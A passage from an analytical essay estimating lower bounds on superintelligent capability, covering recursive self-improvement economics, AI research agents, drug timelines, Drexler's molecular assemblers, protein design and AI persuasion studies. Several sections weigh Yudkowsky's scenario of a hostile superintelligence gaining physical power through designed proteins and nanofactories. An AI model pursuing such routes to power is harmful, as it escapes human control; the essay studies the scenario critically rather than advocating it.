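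They give roughly even odds that such a software feedback loop would sustain itself. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that it might not. They ask what happens when algorithms become 1% more efficient. The gain affects the search for further improvements directly, usually by leaving harder ones to find. It also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help with the search. Write a for the direct effect, b for the effect of better algorithms on capability, and c for the effect of capability on the search, each as a percentage change per 1%. Progress then accelerates without any extra people or chips only if

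a + b × c > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines models' results on many tests. Each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. Such reports can be wrong. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed the AI tools of the time made them faster, but they were 19% slower with them. Even if the figure passes 15%, a shortage of good data or of chips for experiments could lower it again. The conservative scenario doesn't depend on this figure because it needs no feedback loop.

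### What counts as a researcher

Both scenarios count AI systems as researchers, which still overstated their abilities in 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results on the conference's scale of one to six, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

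The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But they showed poor judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. An AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Each spent less than half its budget. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

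Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the question their own way, knew that a machine had written the papers. But the agents did not fail for lack of time. Running them ten thousand times faster would probably have taken under a minute and still produced a bad paper. A superintelligence would by definition have the judgement they lacked. The study is therefore better evidence of how far off parity is than of what would follow it.

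### From effort to progress

Extra research effort does not bring progress in proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ / A^β.

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and α is a constant that makes the formula fit the present. λ is set at 0.75, so a hundred times the effort in a given year brings only about 32 times the progress, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. β is set at 2.4, which makes further improvements harder as technology advances.

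The evidence for β comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared research effort with its results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Since 1930 the effective number of researchers has grown about twentyfold, while technology has kept improving at roughly the same rate. In the best-known case, computer chips, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The usual explanation is that people find the easy ideas first.

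From these figures one can calculate how much research effort must grow to fit a century of progress into a decade. Keeping progress at its normal pace for a hundred years requires effort to grow 4% a year, which multiplies it by about 50. Making that progress ten times faster throughout requires a further factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, so effort must grow a little over a thousandfold in total. MacAskill and Moorhouse compound the growth slightly differently and get a minimum of about 600, which they round up to one doubling a year. In the conservative scenario, effort grows by a factor of ten million, which they calculate would bring more than three hundred years of progress in the decade.

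The factor of 50 also makes the human forecast less certain than it sounds. Increasing research effort that much by adding researchers alone would require about 500 million of them by 2125, and the world's population is growing by less than 1% a year. Without AI, the next century might well bring less progress than the last one did.

### Thinking in place of laboratories

So far S has consisted entirely of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs equipment, hands and waiting time, and in a footnote they split it into thinking, C, and physical inputs, P:

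S = C^0.7 × P^0.3.

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of research spending. If P never grows, thinking has to increase about ten thousandfold, instead of a thousandfold, to produce a century of progress in the decade. A ten-millionfold increase is still far more than enough, but the growth formula then gives about 170 years of progress instead of more than three hundred.

This result depends on the shape of the formula. With P fixed, every doubling of C raises S by 62%, however many doublings have gone before. A laboratory with one microscope could make up for having no others, given enough thought about what to look at. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in this formula. Below 1, there is a ceiling on what extra thinking can do by itself. Suppose the elasticity were 0.25, with the same shares at the start. Then

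S = (0.7 × C^(−3) + 0.3 × P^(−3))^(−1/3),

and if P stays at 1 while C grows without limit, S never gets above about 1.5. Progress would speed up by about a third at first, then slow again as ideas became harder to find. With P fixed, the choice of elasticity alone makes the difference between about 170 years of progress in the decade and about eleven.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a more pessimistic formula, based on a suggestion by the economist Phil Trammell. In it, the rate of progress grows only with the logarithm of research effort, because once researchers are doing all the work that can be done in parallel, additional researchers can only wait for the next experiment. Even if ideas do not get harder to find, ten million times the effort raises the rate only about thirteenfold by the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, the average over the decade is about seven times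 the normal rate, which gives about seventy years of progress. The total would be lower if ideas also became harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under this formula their case "no longer seems clear".

They mainly reply that abundant thinking would change the physical side too. Researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the best possible experiments, reanalyze old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Investors would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, so P would not stay fixed. I find these arguments persuasive against a hard ceiling, but they do not include a numerical estimate.

 

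They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century of progress could come from mathematics, computing and theory even if medicine made none. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a field that becomes very productive tends to produce cheaper output and shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did. Its gains then count for less in the average. Progress in other fields would also do little for a patient waiting for a cure.

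### Writing software and releasing it

The figure of 0.25 comes from measurements in software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete lines of code to agents that work alone.

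| What they counted | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still review the changes, combine them and decide what to release. The bottleneck formula would give about this result if writing code were a quarter of the work. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

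Developers may choose to adopt a tool just as they get busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with a paid GitHub subscription without AI features, and its effect faded to nothing within weeks. They could not see companies' private software, and they could judge quality only indirectly. The size of the gain is also uncertain for the earlier tools. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) applied a different method to 160,097 developers and estimated that productivity had risen by only 3.6% by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

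The study is evidence about what happens when one step speeds up and the others don't, and a fast mind that has to wait for a laboratory would be in the same position. We can infer little about laboratory research from the specific elasticity between machine-written code and human review. A superintelligence could also do the reviewing, as copies of Claude did for much of the port of Bun.

### Amodei's forecast for biology

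In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, forecast that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he meant millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed for days or weeks without supervision. The system would have no body but could direct laboratory robots and people. Amodei's company sells AI, and he calls his figures guesses.

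He starts by claiming that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few people often make them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy searching. Many of these discoveries could also have come sooner. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool some 25 years after first noticing it. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with far more talented researchers.

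The history of CRISPR supports him only in part. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA in 1987, but they did not recognise that the stretches between the repeats came from viruses until 2005, after other scientists had sequenced enough viral genomes to compare. An experiment in 2007 then proved that CRISPR was a defence against viruses. A more intelligent reader of the 1987 paper would still have needed the viral sequences to find the connection.

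Amodei himself lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- missing data, as in particle physics
- complexity that nobody can untangle, as in chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails
- laws, habits and other constraints that people impose
- the laws of physics

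He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He doubts that anyone could do 100 years of biology in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and not all will work the first time.

The 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. Part of his description has come true, since AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The part about working alone for weeks on open questions does not fit the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, though possibly much further. His forecast for medicine has not yet been tested.

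A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it will be to measure a speed-up in research. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group is right, some of the slow work was done before Claude began, so nobody can infer the speed-up from the date of the announcement.

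### The making of one drug

Drug development has better records. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical durations for each stage in *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010). Finding a compound that acts on a chosen target and refining it takes 4.5 years, and testing it in animals takes one year. The three phases of human trials take 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 years. Approval and launch take another 1.5 years, for a total of 13.5 years.

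These figures do not separate thinking from laboratory work. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the first 4.5 years is thinking.

| Years | Today | No thinking time | No laboratory time either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory and animals | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 |
| Human trials | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 | 11.25 | 8 |

With instant thinking, the drug arrives 1.2 times sooner. Even if a superintelligence could design a perfect compound without any lab work, people would still wait eight years for it, so the assumption about the first 4.5 years matters little. But the table leaves out the research that identifies a target. For Alzheimer's disease, that research has already taken decades, and better thinking might save much of that time.

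The Covid-19 vaccines came close to a real test of this. Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, eleven months after the design was settled. Designing it in two days relied on many years of earlier work on messenger RNA and on related viruses.

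### Which steps better thinking could shorten

Eleven months is much less than eight years, so the length of trials isn't fixed. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Fewer patients take less time to recruit, and a larger effect makes the regulators' decision easier. He thinks the vaccines could have been approved in about two months, and he allows about a year from start to finish for future drugs that work very well.

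Better thinking could also prevent failures by improving the choice of drugs to test. By Paul and colleagues' figures, only about 12% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, so companies test eight or nine for each success. Some of the information needed to choose better already exists. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success*, found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked their target to the disease. Choosing better wouldn't shorten the trial of a drug that works, but it would free patients and clinics for trials of other drugs, and fewer programmes would have to start again.

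Follow-up time is harder to cut. The vaccine trials finished quickly because the virus was widespread and people who were going to catch it did so within months. Alzheimer's disease progresses slowly, so a trial commonly follows patients for 18 months to see whether a drug has slowed it. A trial of a drug against ageing might take decades. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead, such as a protein in the blood, but someone must first run a long trial to show that changing the sign changes the disease. Amodei hopes that better cell models and simulations will make some human testing unnecessary, but no existing simulation of a human body comes close to doing that.

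Some of the delay comes from rules. After the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine's trial results came out, almost a month passed before advisers met to review it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may be partly because the American regulator has to announce such meetings 15 days ahead. A superintelligence could prepare a flawless application overnight, but the notice period would still apply unless a government changed it.

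### How far the floor falls

A decade of drug development under today's rules would therefore bring far less than a century's progress. Suppose each new drug in a line depends on what doctors learned from trials of the last. If only the thinking took no time, ten years would bring twelve years' progress at today's pace, which happens to be close to the eleven that the formula with an elasticity of 0.25 gives for research in general. If the laboratory stage took no time either, ten years would bring about seventeen years' progress. The argument supports a larger gain only if we assume shorter trials.

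A superintelligence could work on many lines of drug research at once, so the decade might still produce far more drugs than a normal one, up to the number that the available patients and clinics can test. In mathematics or theoretical physics, where little work has to wait for a laboratory, the lower bound stays near a full century of research. For medicine to match that, most drugs would have to go from design to approval in a little over a year. The Covid vaccines did, but they could be tested during a pandemic, and governments paid for factories before the results were known.

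## Molecular machines, with living cells as the existence proof

Nobody has built a factory that assembles objects molecule by molecule, and no field of specialists expects one by a given date, as drug researchers might expect a new treatment. A lower bound that includes such factories therefore needs other support. Drexler, who popularized the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, points to living cells, which already build things out of molecules, and to calculations from known physics, which suggest that other machines could do it faster and with harder materials.

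Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, devices that guide chemical reactions by precisely positioning reactive molecules. A set of assemblers could build another set, so their number could grow quickly. Yudkowsky has long used this technology as his minimum example of how a hostile superintelligence could gain physical power, and he treats the engineering studies behind it as lower bounds. Whether they are lower bounds depends on how Drexler reached his results.

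### Designing what nobody can build yet

Exploratory engineering aims only to show that a certain kind of device would work if somebody had one, whereas ordinary engineering has to deliver something that a factory can make now, at a price someone will pay. Drexler's main technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), takes the exploratory approach and uses only established physics and chemistry, so its designs can't depend on a discovery that nobody has made. Where a number is uncertain, the book assumes an unfavorable value and makes the design strong enough to work anyway. It doesn't predict when anyone will build the devices, and it doesn't need to explain how to build them.

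The safety margins matter most. Suppose a part must withstand a load r, the calculated strength is p, and the calculation could be wrong by a factor of e. The part passes if

p / e > r.

If a part's calculated strength is ten times its load and the calculation could be off by a factor of three, the part can still hold more than three times its load. It shows that the job is possible, even if a commercial engineer would call it wastefully heavy. Its performance is therefore a floor, since later engineers can only improve on it.

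An argument that molecular machines are possible is not a forecast of when, or whether, anyone will build them. In an exchange of letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler compared his studies with work on spaceflight before Sputnik. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, showed correctly in 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could in principle leave the Earth. Sputnik was launched 54 years later, a date he could not have worked out from his equations. His example is also a favourable one, because spaceflight was achieved. Fusion power stations follow from known physics too, and engineers have been trying to build a practical one since the 1950s.

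A margin protects against a miscalculated value but not against an effect the analyst forgot. A tenfold margin covers a bond that turns out to be half as strong as calculated. But if two tools stick together whenever they touch, making both stronger doesn't help.

Critics add that a consistent design is no evidence that anyone can build it unless somebody can describe a path to building it. Defenders of exploratory engineering answer that with so many possible paths, at least one should have no fatal flaw. This answer works only if the paths could fail for different reasons. If ten independent paths each have a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89 per cent. But if all ten rely on the same untested reaction, and that reaction has a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that any of them works is at most 20 per cent.

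### From cells to stiffer machines

Drexler's argument starts with what biologists have measured in living cells. A gut bacterium can copy itself in about 20 minutes in good conditions. Its ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions, adding up to about 20 amino acids a second and making roughly one mistake per several thousand amino acids. Many bacteria swim with a rotary motor that turns hundreds of times a second. So neither heat nor quantum uncertainty makes molecular machines impossible in general.

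The second step rests on calculation. Proteins are soft, and diamond is at least a hundred times stiffer. Stiffness matters because heat makes every small object shake. For an arm of stiffness κ at temperature T, the typical size of the shaking is

σ = √(kT / κ),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm can aim at one of them. Large errors are rare, and they get rarer very quickly as stiffness goes up. Such an arm is about 170,000 times less likely to be 0.1 nanometres off target than exactly on it. Doubling the stiffness raises that figure to about 30 billion. This is a case where a generous margin costs little and helps a lot.

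Small machines should also be fast. A part moving at a given speed completes a path a million times shorter in a millionth of the time, and in each cycle it handles material in proportion to its size. If a metre-wide machine processes its own weight in twelve days, a machine a millionth as wide would do so in about a second. Friction and heat reduce the gain, because small parts have a lot of surface for their volume, so Drexler's designs run well below the speeds the materials could withstand. He still calculated that one device could carry out a million chemical steps a second, and a system of them could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

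No one has measured any of these last figures. Cells prove that soft machines can work in water and build from a limited range of materials, but they are weak evidence about dry machines made of diamond. They are equally good evidence for two explanations of why evolution never produced diamond gears. Perhaps no series of small, useful changes leads to such gears, in which case a designer could still build them, or perhaps they are unworkable.

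In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), economist Robin Hanson doubted that Drexler's factories would be self-sufficient. He argued that cells make most of what they need, but human economies have moved towards factories that depend on thousands of suppliers. He also argued that a single device that made everything, and handled its own quality control, waste and repairs, would need artificial intelligence far beyond anything available when he wrote. Yudkowsky answered that computer chips already carry out trillions of operations with no person watching, because their parts behave so regularly. He expected automation to grow gradually. Hanson agreed, but added that an automated factory could still buy its inputs from other factories.

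The point about AI does little to weaken a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because the argument already assumes the intelligence. The point about suppliers is harder to dismiss, because a machine that needs inputs from a hundred companies depends on their cooperation.

### Fingers, enzymes and water

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that to control a reaction, a machine would need a finger for every atom involved. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit, since they are made of atoms themselves, and too sticky, since an atom might stay bonded to a finger. He wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes this passage, and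 its account of the dispute takes his side.

Drexler and several colleagues published a rebuttal that year, and in 2003 he challenged Smalley in open letters. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would move whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, have no fingers either, and neither do ribosomes.

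Smalley agreed that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes work in water, so such an assembler could not build anything that water destroys. Biology makes a wide variety of things, but it cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. Smalley asked how such a machine could then build a radio or a laser. He wrote that if Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, it was a vast field that had eluded chemists for centuries, and he asked to hear about it.

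Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, no living cells and no swarms of roaming robots. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, whereas ordinary chemistry relies on random collisions in a liquid. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could do some of what a solvent does. Keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would have to choose other conditions or build something else.

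In his last letter Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but seldom the one you want. To get that one, he argued, you need something very like an enzyme, a large group of atoms arranged around the site in a complicated way to guide the molecules. He had seen no convincing argument that positioning alone would work reliably for more than "a very, very short list" of reactions.

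The claim about water is the weaker part of Smalley's case. Chemists routinely make silicon crystals and metals without water, though not by positioning molecules one at a time. Alexander Klibanov and Aleksey Zaks showed in 1984 that some enzymes also work in organic solvents with only traces of water. In a June 2004 letter, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who accepted Smalley's conclusions but none who would endorse the argument that controlled synthesis needs water.

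His point about the short list is much better. A designer can use the formula for a shaking arm to calculate where the molecule will be, but not what will happen when it touches something. But a short list might be enough. Cells make all their proteins from about twenty amino acids. In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of Drexler's allies, calculated that nine kinds of tool, made of carbon, hydrogen and germanium, could build diamond structures and more of the tools. Only experiments can settle whether this works, and nobody has tried all nine.

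The New Atlantis (2004), an American journal about technology and society, judged that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he published his detailed analysis. That was a fair comment on the critics, but the lack of a disproof doesn't show that he was right, so it can't establish a lower bound. Drexler had asked for an independent review, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council carried out something close to one. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, speed or error rates such systems might achieve, and it recommended experiments.

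### What happened when people tried diamond

The main attempt to follow the plan was the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle. They proposed a factory that might fit on a desk and turn simple fuels such as natural gas or propane into atomically precise products made of diamond-like material. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) examined their progress in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. The title comes from Yudkowsky's phrase for what a superintelligence might build.

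The collaboration began in the early 2000s and planned four stages: place atoms on diamond with a tool, build complex structures that way, run many tools in parallel, and make a factory that can copy itself. Its members hoped to finish the first three by 2023 and have factories on sale by 2030. They had far less money than they asked for. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on their list was theoretical.

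One of those papers simulated the most basic operation, in which a tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and withdraws. Nothing at that scale can grip by friction, so the tool has to bond with the atoms and then break the bond. According to titotal, this is like laying a brick by gluing your hand to it and then tearing your hand away. Lowering the atoms into place was easy, but they tended to come away with the tool when it withdrew, because that took less energy than leaving them behind. In the simulation, a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. Two tools that met would also fuse. In a later paper, members of the collaboration used a more advanced simulation and found that the germanium tip worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

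Only one team tried experiments, the group of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticized Drexler's ideas in detail before he joined the project. The group gave up on diamond after ten months. Moriarty told titotal that only one group had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant diamond surface, and without such images nobody can tell whether the atoms are in place. The Nottingham group moved to silicon, where they used a probe tip to flip a pair of atoms back and forth. The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s without anyone placing even a few carbon atoms on diamond.

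Other work on molecular machines has gone better. IBM researchers spelled "IBM" in xenon atoms in 1990, and in 2003 another team moved selected silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. British chemists have built a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up a molecule, carries it across and releases it. Researchers can fold DNA into boxes and flasks, and one group used a DNA device against tumours in mice. But none of this work has produced a machine that makes a stiff part for another machine.

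Titotal guesses that Drexler's kind of factory is at least 60 years away at the current pace, if it is possible at all. Titotal expects that a very capable AI would speed up the work, but less than enthusiasts imagine, because accurate quantum simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer and someone still has to prepare samples and repair instruments.

### How much the failure counts against the floor

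Readers of titotal's post objected that it was mostly about human research in the next decade or so, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about a superintelligence. They have a point, since one experimental team working on diamond for ten months is a very small sample of human effort, and human failure wouldn't prove that a superintelligence would fail too. But titotal didn't need to prove that. Yudkowsky had presented this technology as something a superintelligence could certainly build, so he needs positive evidence that it works. The best evidence available for diamond came from simulations, and the results were mixed.

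Another reply is that diamond was never essential. Evolution has explored living chemistry, human engineers have explored metals and semiconductors, and a designer who could combine the two might make things that neither has come close to making. That seems likely enough, but it changes the argument. If m₀ is a diamond factory that turns out not to work, the lower bound that rested on it disappears, and the hybrid needs its own evidence. One reader of the post made a similar complaint about people who swap one mechanism for another without becoming less confident in the conclusion.

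The hybrid does have better evidence for its first stage. Drexler never expected anyone to start with diamond. His 2003 letters describe people first building simple machines from molecules that assemble themselves in liquid, then using those machines to gain some control over where reactions happen, and working up to harder materials. Proteins are the obvious starting point, so the chances of the whole sequence depend partly on how well anyone can design them.

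### A test from 2008

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. For fifty years biologists tried to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) supposed that a superintelligence could solve this problem well enough to design proteins for chosen jobs. It could then have the proteins made and use them as crude molecular machines to build better ones. He imagined this taking about a week after the problem was solved. He offered it as just one scenario he had thought of, and noted that a mind a million times faster than his could do over 19,000 years of thinking in that week to find something better.

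In 2008 people had good reasons to doubt even the first part. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids can take three positions, the chain has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, too many for any computer to check. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-complete, even in a highly simplified model. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

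The proof that protein folding is computationally hard to predict covers the hardest chains anyone could write down, so it doesn't rule out a method that works on real proteins. Those mostly fold within seconds, and evolution has kept the ones that fold reliably. A method that works on them is useful even if it fails on other chains. Living cells were a limited existence proof here. They showed that folding happens quickly in nature, which made it plausible that there were regularities to find, but didn't guarantee that a computer could find them.

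In November 2020 AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins. At a contest where groups predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, its median score was 92.4 out of 100. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold usually gives one fixed shape for a molecule that may move between several, and it does poorly on proteins that have no stable shape.

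So Yudkowsky was right that the problem could be solved, but the result supports his wider view less than it first appears to. AlphaFold is a specialized system that does one job, not a superintelligence. Once a research team has solved a problem, it follows that a superintelligence could solve it too, but that doesn't show how much further a superintelligence would get. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and from the sequences of related proteins in different species, rather than deriving its answers from physics. A superintelligence without those data would have had a much harder job.

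In December 2008, during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky also wrote that it would be hard to get human-like performance at biological research without a whole mind behind it. AlphaFold doesn't contradict this, because it removed one difficult step from the research and people still decide what to study and what the answer means.

### Designing proteins that evolution never made

Designing proteins turned out to be partly a separate problem from predicting how natural ones fold. Drexler argued in 1981, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that people might manage design first. A designer can choose a chain that is unusually stable and easy to understand, while a biologist has to explain whatever chain evolution produced. Drexler's argument was exploratory engineering, with the extra stability as a safety margin, and it was correct. In 2003, 17 years before AlphaFold's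 success, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues made Top7, a protein with a shape unknown in nature. By 2008 Baker's laboratory had also designed enzymes for reactions that no known natural enzyme carries out.

Progress has been fast since then. South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine built on a computer-designed protein in 2022. The following year Baker's group published RFdiffusion, an AI system that generates new proteins somewhat as image generators produce pictures. When the group used it to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, 19 per cent of the designs they tested worked, roughly a hundred times the earlier rate. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind. In 2025 his group published enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a reaction in several steps, and antibodies that attach to their targets almost exactly as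 planned. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, said its new system was more than twice as accurate as the latest AlphaFold on a hard test of predicting how drugs fit unfamiliar proteins. The company kept the method secret, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

In 2008, the second part of Yudkowsky's scenario, designing proteins for chosen jobs, was mostly a forecast. These results show that humans can now do it, at least for jobs such as attaching to a target, and a superintelligence with the same laboratories and data should do no worse.

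A machine needs parts that move together, and researchers have shown little of this so far. In 2022 Alexis Courbet, Baker and colleagues published protein axles and rotors that assemble themselves as intended. Images showed the rotor at several angles to the axle. But the parts have no fuel, so any turning comes from heat and is equally likely in either direction. Natural motors work far better. No published protein machine, natural or designed, can build stiff, dry parts by placing reactive molecules one at a time, which the later part of the scenario requires.

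The scenario's one-week timeline is also untested. A laboratory usually takes several weeks to make and test one round of new proteins, so the scenario requires either much faster laboratories or designs that work at the first attempt. A designer can partly make up for failures by trying many versions at once. If a device needed 20 new parts and each design had a 19 per cent chance of working, making 30 versions of every part would give about a 96 per cent chance of at least one good version of each. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and covers only whether each part works individually. Testing whether the 20 parts work together would still require assembling them.

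## Persuasion and forecasting, where critics say humans are near the limit

Some people claim that humans are already close to the limit in persuading others and predicting events, though hardly anyone would say the same about human chemists designing proteins. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which mainly argues that society will take decades to adopt AI.

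These critics accept that machines have far surpassed people at chess, where fast calculation decides the result, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In this comparison, the humans may work in teams and use simple automated tools.

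The critics argue that both tasks have a high "irreducible error": chance partly decides how an election or a conversation turns out, and no amount of thought can remove that part. They believe trained people already get nearly everything else right. They are therefore trying to set an upper bound, putting u, the most that any strategy can achieve, at about the level of a good human team. If they are right, the lower bound set by human performance in these two fields is close to u, and a superintelligence would gain little from being cleverer than us.

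Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim with an argument rather than forecasting results. On persuasion, they mainly criticise a study in which language models tried to convince people of a claim or get them to donate a £20 bonus to charity. People risk nothing by agreeing with a claim in a survey, and they often give to charity anyway, so Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such tests can show whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that humans are near the limit. They also concede that it's unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience.

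### What human persuaders can do

In a study published in 2016 by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, 56 canvassers went door to door in South Florida and talked to voters about transgender people for around ten minutes each. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Afterwards, the voters' feelings towards transgender people were about ten points warmer on a scale of 0 to 100, and the change was still there three months later.

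Persuading people how to vote is much harder. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. So the lower bound set by human persuaders depends heavily on what they want to change. The result could mean that voters are nearly impossible to persuade, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, or that campaigns are bad at persuading them.

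### Debate champions and canvassers against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, compared AI directly with expert persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

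The experts had good conditions in some respects. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals by vote, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point.

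| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

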